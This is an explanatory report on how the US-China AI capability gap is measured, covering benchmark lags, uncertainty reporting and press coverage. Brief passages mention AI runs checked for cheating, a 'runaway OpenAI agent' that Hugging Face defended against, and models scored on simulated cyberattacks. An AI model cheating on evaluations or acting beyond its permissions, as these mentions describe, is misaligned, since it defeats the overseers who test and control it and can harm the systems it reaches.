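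The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro also depends on the date used, and a headline could accurately have used any of three figures. The model was 52 days behind on 23 October, when it first became available, and The Next Web, a technology news site, reported its release that month. It was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot AI published the weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag keeps growing until another open model sets a record.

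On that December day Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Kimi's score was 8 percent lower than the leader's, a gap nearly three times the 3 percent that China Daily reported in October, citing Bloomberg Intelligence. The two percentages come from different dates and probably different scales, so they aren't evidence that China fell further behind.

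Raschka's comparison also separates a model's country from its openness. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind the best American closed model on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, which put it 84 days ahead of Ergo.

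## What evaluators report and what statistical guidance asks for

A reader who wants to recompute a gap under a different rule needs to know how many attempts each model made, how the evaluator combined them and how uncertain the result is. Publishers differ widely in how much of this they disclose, as the table below shows. The Arena figure is the number of votes a model needs before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

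| Evaluator | Attempts per task | How it combines them | Uncertainty it shows | Interval on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 report | Not stated | Mean; maximum for PortBench | Standard error per benchmark, 95% interval on aggregate ability | No |
| Epoch AI, its own test runs | 16 or 8 on three benchmarks, for most models | Mean | One standard error either side | No |
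| Epoch AI, index | Uses its own and other testers' scores | Best score across a model's settings | 90% interval per model | For open against closed models; only a range for the US–China lag |
| Artificial Analysis | 1, 3 or 5 | Mean | Index given as a single number | No |
| Arena | At least 1,000 votes per model | Rating fitted to the votes | Interval and range of ranks per model | No |
| METR | 6 to 8 | Curve fitted to success rates | 95% interval per model | No |
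| Stanford HAI | None of its own; uses Arena ratings | Best model per country | Gap given as a single number | No |

Only Epoch AI reports an interval for a difference between groups, and only for one of its two comparisons. Readers can't always calculate an interval themselves. CAISI reports a standard error for almost every score but not the number of attempts, so readers can't convert its scores into pass@k or pass^k.

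Epoch AI also lets outsiders see the individual answers, and how it scored them, on most of the benchmarks it runs itself. Anyone can use these records to compare two models task by task, which is more useful than an error bar on each total. Epoch withholds the logs for one mathematics benchmark because of copyright, and for FrontierMath it shows only ten public questions.

Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests in its index once, three of them three times and two of them five times. The single-run tests carry 45 percent of the weight, but most of them are large, with up to 3,000 questions, while the repeated tests have only 40 to 132 tasks each. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks, and we ignore the error in AA-Briefcase's Elo rating, the standard error of the index is about 1.1 points, and more than nine tenths of the variance comes from four small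 test sets that together carry half the weight. An unpaired gap between two models would then have a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 points either side. Under those assumptions, noise would not explain a lead of 11 points but could easily explain a lead of 1 or 2.

Arena accounts for uncertainty by publishing a range of ranks for each model. It explains that a model's best rank assumes its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom, while its worst rank assumes the reverse. Two models count as tied if their ranges overlap. This rule is stricter than a test of the difference. If two models each have a margin of *m* points, their intervals separate only when the lead exceeds 2*m*, but a 95 percent interval on the difference excludes zero once the lead exceeds about 1.4*m*. Stanford HAI's 39-point American lead would therefore count as a tie at margins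 of 20 to 27 points each, even though it would be statistically significant.

### METR's intervals

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the "hierarchical bootstrap" that METR uses to calculate its intervals. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap samples families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the refitted horizons gives the interval. This method accounts for related tasks, repeated attempts and the choice of tasks, so it covers more sources of uncertainty than most published error bars.

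The resulting intervals are very wide for the strongest models. Cotra (2026) quotes a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is more than 15 months of progress at the 4.3-month doubling time METR estimated at the start of 2026. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

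METR fits each model separately, so the intervals for two models can't simply be combined into an interval for their ratio. Both models are usually tested on the same tasks, so a bootstrap that drew the same tasks for both at each step would remove the error they share.

The ratio also depends on choices that the bootstrap leaves out. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and generally affected weaker models less. If the frontier model's horizon fell by 35 percent and the follower's did not change, a fourfold gap would shrink to 2.6-fold, or from 7.2 months to 5.0 at the November doubling time. Better results on short tasks can also lower a frontier model's horizon. When METR's analyst replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to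 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

Changing the tasks has an even larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent on the new tasks and test software, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The ratios of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, though the models were the same.

METR also tested each type of curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results. A version that gave every model the same steepness predicted best. With that version, the 50 and 80 percent horizons would no longer give different ratios for a comparison such as o3 against DeepSeek-R1.

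The uncertainty in human task times matters less. When ErnestScribbler included it, METR's intervals widened by 14 percent.

### How common error bars are

Most benchmarks report less than METR does. Stanford HAI's survey of AI cites audits of widely used benchmarks, which found that many do not report statistical significance or provide scripts for repeating the results. The survey also gives no uncertainty interval for its own 2.7 percent figure.

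A survey of 13 benchmarks found that AlpacaEval, in which a model judges other models' answers, and Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) publish intervals that reflect the sampling of questions or votes. None of the 13 separated out the variation caused by prompts or temperature. This omission matters more on large benchmarks. Extra questions narrow the interval without reducing the variation from prompts and judges, so the interval misses the true value more often.

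Error bars don't cover all the variation between reported scores. Anthropic announced a score of 65 percent on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got 55 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the 10-point difference, which is more than three standard errors, to test settings. It adds that testers often don't disclose their prompt or temperature, which makes such differences hard to trace.

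A score averaged over repeated runs can be precise and still not measure the intended ability. The Chinese model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15 percent over 16 runs on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would average 25 percent. The model often failed to write its answer in the required format, and Epoch AI gives such answers no credit. A comparison with an American model on this test would partly measure how well each follows formatting instructions.

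### What the guidance recommends

In AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself or on similar questions in general, and to use a method that fits. The usual shortcut for the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for accuracy on similar questions, but NIST found that it gives unnecessarily wide intervals for accuracy on the benchmark itself, because it counts the error from sampling questions as well as the error from sampling the model's attempts at them.

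NIST demonstrates a third method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it uses the same formula as CAISI's item response model, but treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. When NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than the simpler methods did, with similar estimates of accuracy.

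The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The simplest form of the method assumes that the same questions are easy for every AI system. That is doubtful when the systems have different strengths, as with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and if the assumption fails, the interval on the gap will be too narrow. Evaluators can extend the formula to let each system have its own strengths, and they can run some checks on the method's assumptions. The method also needs results for each question from many models, which evaluators have but seldom publish. Its advantage is that a single fit gives the difference in ability between any two models, with an interval.

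*Don't Pass@𝑘* proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian method that needs much less data and gives a probability distribution for each model's pass rate. If the prior (the starting assumption) treats every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, *c* successes in *n* attempts give a distribution with a mean of (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). When every model gets the same number of attempts, this mean ranks them exactly as the ordinary mean does. The method also handles results with several grades, such as correct, partly correct and refused, and takes almost no computing time.

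On the simulated network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts, the Bayesian estimate of the pass rate is 17 percent for Kimi K3 and 58 percent for the American model with six completions. The gap is 42 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 73, and the probability that the American model's pass rate is higher is 98.8 percent. Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.06 for the same comparison, just short of significance. That test is conservative with small counts, while the Bayesian result depends on the prior, so an evaluator should choose one method before seeing the results.

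Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, had a similar debate in 2021. Training was so expensive that researchers often trained each program only a few times per game and compared average scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the runs separately for each game. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median and is less affected by extreme scores than the mean.

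The interquartile mean of the nine gaps between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which drops the two smallest and the two largest, is 10.8 points, between the median of 6 and the mean of 14.4. It leaves out the gaps on the hacking challenges and PortBench, which are probably the most important results in the table. Trimming works well when extreme scores are flukes, but a capability gap may consist mainly of extreme scores, so evaluators who report an interquartile mean should also list every gap.

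NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) is a draft of voluntary practices for running evaluations, open for comment until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that several runs per task should be a basic requirement. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, covers how to run evaluations but not how to interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. It therefore offers little help with comparing two countries, which is a question of interpretation.

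### Cost and maximum scores

Evaluators have good reasons for running few attempts. The joint test of Kimi K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts by one model on one network could use up to a billion. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model it measures. In theory those take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check for cheating. More attempts would add to both the checking and the computing bill.

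Evaluators can save money by choosing questions well. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 65 models on 109,564 questions to predict how a new model would do on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted. Its method picks each question based on the model's earlier answers, favouring questions that are informative about many tasks. After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Taking the price of each question into account cut the tokens needed for that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

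An average error of 7 points is fine for a rough ranking but too large for measuring most gaps between frontier and follower models. The error was still between 5 and 6 points after 128 questions. The main analysis also leaves out models that reason at length before answering, which now make up the frontier, although a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them. Adaptive testing is better suited to choosing which tasks to repeat than to replacing repeated attempts.

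The other objection is that security agencies want to know what a model can do at all, which an average doesn't show. The NIST draft allows for this, saying that high-stakes risk assessments may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour. Artificial Analysis also uses different rules for different purposes, scoring most tests by the mean but using pass^5 for a data analysis test outside its index.

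A best result should still be reported with the number of attempts. If Kimi K3's true pass rate on the network is 10 percent, ten attempts had a 65 percent chance of producing at least one completion, and three would have had only a 27 percent chance. An agency with the budget for only three attempts would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack. Z.ai's best-of-three scoring of GLM-5.3 is defensible for the same purpose, as long as nobody compares the result with another model's average or with a best of ten. If evaluators publish the counts for all attempts, readers can calculate both the best result and the pass rate, which they can't do from the best result alone.

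METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### A reporting standard for a gap

A published gap should come with seven pieces of information:

1. The raw counts of successes and attempts for each model, by task where security allows.
2. The number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them, with the budget and settings.
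3. The rule for choosing the models that stand for each group, and their release dates.
4. The benchmarks and their weights, with the version of any index.
5. The unit. A percentage needs its denominator, and a lag in months needs the rule for calling two models equal.
6. An interval on the difference itself, with its level and whether it covers only these tasks or similar ones too.
7. The result under one reasonable alternative choice, preferably the one that changes it most.

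On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A leading American model, one of the two that did best, completed it in 6 of 10. The test covers a single network, so the pass rates are not weighted. The measured gap in pass rate is 50 percentage points. The Bayesian estimate is 42 points, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 73 that reflects only variation between attempts on this network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so its measured lead over Kimi K3 is 20 points, with an interval of −16 to 49.

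## How policymakers and the press read the figures

Stanford HAI gave no interval for its 2.7 percent figure, but the same chapter included several warnings that most readers of the news coverage never saw. Much the same happened with CAISI's eight-month figure in May and the Kimi K3 results in July.

### "Effectively closed"

In April 2026 Stanford HAI listed among its main findings that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Within days Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported that the gap "has largely closed". Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had "nearly closed" it, and Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, called it "near zero" in a headline.

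By Stanford HAI's own numbers, the American lead on the Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, with ups and downs in between. The lead was still far smaller than in 2023, but the large fall had happened by early 2025. Stanford HAI counted the 39-point lead as a closed gap, yet in the same list of findings it wrote that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened" because it had grown from 7 points to 49. Under the Arena's formula, the leader would win 56 percent of the votes with a 39-point lead and 57 percent with a 49-point lead.

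Rogelberg did tell readers that the finding rested on Arena scores, which measure how models perform relative to each other. Others mixed up the units. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had collapsed from "17.5-31.6 percentage points" in May 2023 to 2.7 percent. The older numbers match gaps that the 2025 edition of the AI Index gave for two benchmarks, the exam questions of MMLU and the Python problems of Chen and colleagues. They are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, while the 2.7 percent is a ratio of ratings based on votes, so comparing them can't show a trend.

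The United Nations University wrote that six companies were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI had said this only of the first four, all of them American. Alibaba was 54 points behind the leader and DeepSeek was 79 behind. Stanford HAI had made this mistake easy to make by following its sentence about four companies with a list of six.

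Stanford HAI made a doubtful claim, which China Daily repeated in October, that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. The chapter describes only one such occasion, in February 2025, and its two accounts conflict. In one passage DeepSeek-R1 is five points behind the American leader, and in another DeepSeek briefly passes it. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023.

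### Eight months

CAISI wrote in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by "about 8 months". It published 95 percent intervals for the underlying scores but none for the lag in months. The missing interval matters little because the American frontier rose quickly over those eight months, from roughly DeepSeek's score of 800 to 1,260, or nearly 60 points a month. A 28-point error in DeepSeek's score would therefore change the estimated lag by only about half a month.

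The choice of benchmarks matters far more. CAISI stated on the same page that DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covered the findings on capability and cost and attributed the eight-month lag to CAISI's aggregate measure. It left out the two-month figure, so its readers would have no reason to suspect that a different set of tests could cut the lag by three quarters.

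UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, explained that the tests measured hacking ability, that 70 of them covered narrow skills, and that the lag was somewhat longer on full simulated attacks. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, presented the four to seven months as a comparison of models in general, in a story that opened by saying China's open-weight models were catching up with America's frontier systems. UK AISI had also warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the latest American jumps in hacking ability.

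### One week in July

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. On the 35 benchmarks the company published, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

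Axios relied mostly on the Arena, where Kimi K3 came first in votes on front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking. By this evidence, Kimi K3 had caught up with models that were weeks old. Axios wrote this in its second sentence, but its headline presented the short lag as no lag.

Axios then compared this Arena figure with CAISI's eight months and concluded that the lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. But CAISI's figure came from benchmarks and the Arena's from votes, so some of the collapse came from the change in measure. The Substack analysis, using Epoch AI's index, put Kimi K3 four to six months behind.

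*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on 22 July, said the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had also released a new model that week, and the article disclosed the ownership. A day later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test, and the newspaper's next headline on the subject described Kimi K3 as "significantly below" its American rivals in hacking power.

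The second article, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), gave Kimi K3's "overall score" as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The score came from ExploitBench alone, and the agencies, who called their tests preliminary, had run the American models without their public safeguards. Those scores put the American models' odds of success at nearly seven times Kimi K3's. In the same week, voters preferred Kimi K3's web pages. Hacking and web design are different skills, so both results can be right, but neither supports a headline about AI as a whole.

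TechInformed showed that a news story can include the caveats. It reported the single benchmark, the wider interval, the missing safeguards and the lack of defenders on the simulated network, and explained that one completed attempt did not measure reliability.

### The gap as an argument

American politicians and companies have argued for tighter export controls on AI chips both when the gap looked small and when it looked large. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which was investigating DeepSeek, concluded that the American lead was probably closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. In another report, the committee attributed China's "lagging model capabilities" to its weak chip industry and complained that Washington was not fully using the resulting dependence. *US hardens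 AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic asked for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

These positions can be consistent, since controls may work and also leak. But the size of the gap alone can't show how well the controls work. That depends on how large the gap would have been without them, which none of the published lags measures.

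At a hearing of the same committee on 16 April 2026, two witnesses drew different conclusions from similar figures. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) testified for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that China was "about seven months behind". He cited Epoch AI's average but left out its range of 4 to 14 months. He argued that independent research would hardly keep Chinese models "consistently a few months behind", whereas distillation naturally would. The omitted range weakens this argument, because a lag that varies more than threefold is not very consistent, and the average hides that variation.

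Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, put the lag at "several months or more". He accepted that distillation was a serious problem, but thought it couldn't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers recognise as real. In his view, export controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it, and have pushed it to build its own chip industry. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had described a similar adaptation in March, with China organising its AI effort around open models and fast deployment because it was short of chips. The paper also placed several organisations in each country near the frontier.

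The second dispute is about open-weight models. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models in American business. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their main evidence was an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release.

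Five months is close to the six to seven that Epoch AI estimated for hacking in October, so the lag had barely changed, if at all. But anyone could now download an ability that Anthropic had restricted, and the chairmen said users could strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. That is a stronger argument than the length of the lag. The chairmen also described break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek's models trail the frontier on every index.

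Opponents of restrictions can also make their case without a large capability gap. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary that appeared on ChinaTechNews, argued that an American ban would handicap American researchers while everyone else, including attackers, kept access. It also noted that the model repository Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a runaway OpenAI agent.

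In the debate over safety rules, some cite a small gap as a reason to move quickly. Axios warned that tougher rules could slow American laboratories just as China accelerates, though it added that looser oversight raises the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) paired those risks with China closing the technology gap in its headline. SPAR, by contrast, argues that reporting parity could itself do harm, because some game-theoretic models suggest that rivals near parity spend less on safety. It also found that the measured gap varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric, so confident claims in either direction have weak support.

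China Daily cited the small gap figures, but its article was less triumphant than its headline. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI found the same pattern, with near equality on standard tests and large gaps on agent tasks.

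### "Up to nine months"

A week after the chairmen dismissed the six-month lag, the website Tom's Hardware published *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), with a headline saying that Chinese models might fall behind "by up to nine months". Both claims can be true, because the chairmen were writing about hacking ability in November and the headline was a worst-case forecast.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story printed in The Business Times, reported that Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A US rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six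 months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose each model from a Chinese laboratory arrives two months behind the frontier, and no other Chinese release improves on it before the next one. If the laboratory releases a model every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. A journalist could report any of these figures. In practice, other laboratories would shorten the lag by releasing models in between, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

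### How people read intervals, trends and rankings

Readers can misunderstand a published confidence interval. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about what a particular interval meant. Both groups endorsed more than three on average, and the researchers did hardly better than the students, who had not yet studied statistical inference.

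People also misread error bars. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in journals to move two averages on a screen until the difference was just statistically significant. The 473 who responded often placed them wrongly, and many treated standard errors and 95 percent intervals as if they were the same. A congressional aide would probably make the same mistake with CAISI's "±" signs, which seem to mean different things in different reports.

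Readers can misjudge exponential trends on both ordinary and logarithmic scales. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria had people continue a series of numbers or a curve that grew exponentially. Commonly, two thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. A logarithmic scale, which METR often uses for its time horizons, turns such a curve into a straight line but can be harder to read. Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. With an ordinary scale, 84 percent answered correctly, compared with 41 percent with a logarithmic one. Readers of a logarithmic chart of time horizons can easily take two parallel lines for a constant gap in ability, when the gap in minutes is doubling every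 few months.

Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that moving up one place in the U.S. News ranking raised an American college's applications by about 1 percent. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the ranks had no effect, even though readers had the data to work them out. Readers evidently respond more to the printed position than to the numbers behind it. The Arena publishes a position for every model, and Axios based its argument on positions.

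Officials are harder to study, but Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, showed policymakers and development practitioners the results of aid programmes. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. None of these experiments used AI charts, so extending their findings from colleges and aid programmes to capability gaps is an inference, but the errors are general enough that people probably make them when reading AI charts too.

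### The case for one number

These experiments could be an argument for publishing less. If readers misunderstand intervals, they can at least remember a single figure. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, observes that the story that China will certainly catch up spreads more widely because it is simple, while the real picture depends on funding, distillation and who uses the models. An official with little time for the subject will remember only one figure anyway, so it is better for a careful evaluator to supply it.

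A better reason to publish a single index is honesty. When a publisher offers six defensible gaps, each side can choose the one it likes, as both sides have done in the debates over export controls. An index with its benchmarks and rules fixed in advance removes that choice. It also lets readers follow changes over time. Lewis found that the order of models on Epoch AI's index is robust, which suggests that a single scale would get the main facts right.

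Fixing the rules of one index doesn't remove the choice of index, because several organisations publish one. Axios could switch from CAISI's suite to the Arena within a few lines, and readers couldn't tell how much of the change in the gap came from the switch. Fixed rules also go out of date as benchmarks saturate, and Artificial Analysis's revision in June widened one gap from 8 points to 11 overnight.

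Publishing a range also does little harm to the publisher's credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a fact with its uncertainty and others saw it without. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. CAISI could therefore have led with "about eight months on our tests, about two on the developer's" with little loss of trust. That wording is still short enough for a headline and is harder to misquote.

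### Which figure answers which question

Even a well-presented headline number answers only one question, and policymakers have several. The examples in the last column use scores discussed earlier.

| Question | Suitable figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse a model that anyone can download? | The best open-weight model's pass@k | Kimi K3 completed the simulated network at least once in ten attempts |
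| Can a firm rely on a model? | Pass^k, or the mean if staff check the results | On the office tasks, Kimi K3 passed 57 percent of single attempts but solved 13 percent of tasks all 20 times |
| How deep is a country's industry? | The mean of each laboratory's best model | A gap of 5.8 index points in December 2025, against 8.7 between the two best models |
| Have chip controls slowed China? | A trend with its interval, on one version of one index | The November rule is too recent to judge |
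| How much time is there for safety work? | The forward-looking lag | 8.6 to 11 months for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, against 4.4 to 6.1 looking backward |

For misuse, the gap itself hardly matters. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, because relative rankings lead to "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". A model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model does it better. The number of attempts, *k*, should reflect what an attacker could afford, and results are needed soon after a model's release. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese release, and complains that the three published by June came weeks or months late. The joint test of Kimi K3 took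 seven days, which is also longer than 72 hours.

The opposite argument applies to reliability. A relative figure helps a firm choose between models, but the average hides how reliably each one performs. Interconnects finds closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores, and names qualities that benchmarks have not captured. Pass^k measures at least one of those qualities. A firm whose staff check every answer can use the mean, since after a failure they only have to repeat the task.

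A country's measured depth depends on which laboratories count as leading. CNAS assesses seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. Averages of only the three or four best-known developers therefore cover just part of the industry, and publishers should choose the list before seeing the scores. The best model's score is the wrong measure of depth because one company's delay, such as Z.ai's in November, would look like a national decline.

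The effect of chip controls is the hardest to judge from these figures. Estimating a trend takes several releases on each side of the date when a rule took effect, and Chinese laboratories set only a handful of records a year. New chips also affect a model only after months of training, so an accurate uncertainty interval would stay wide well into 2027. Even a clear break in the trend would not show that the chip rule caused it, because American companies tightened their measures against distillation in the same months, and one of Reuters' sources named both as reasons for GLM-5.5's delay.

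The time available for safety work depends on how soon others could reach a given level, so the forward-looking lag is the relevant measure. Published estimates of that lag assume that both sides carry on as before. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want American laboratories to slow down should ask what the gap would be if the laboratories did so. They divide China's progress into a homegrown part, from its own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation.

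A follower that is 6 index points behind and gains 1 point a month would catch up in six months if the frontier stopped improving. If half its speed comes from copying ever stronger American models, however, catching up could take up to twelve months once those models stopped improving. The follower could still copy the existing models, so it would probably lose most of its speed only as it came close to them, and the time needed would fall between six and twelve months. Effective measures against distillation would push it towards twelve. The backward-looking lag does not measure how long catching up would take.
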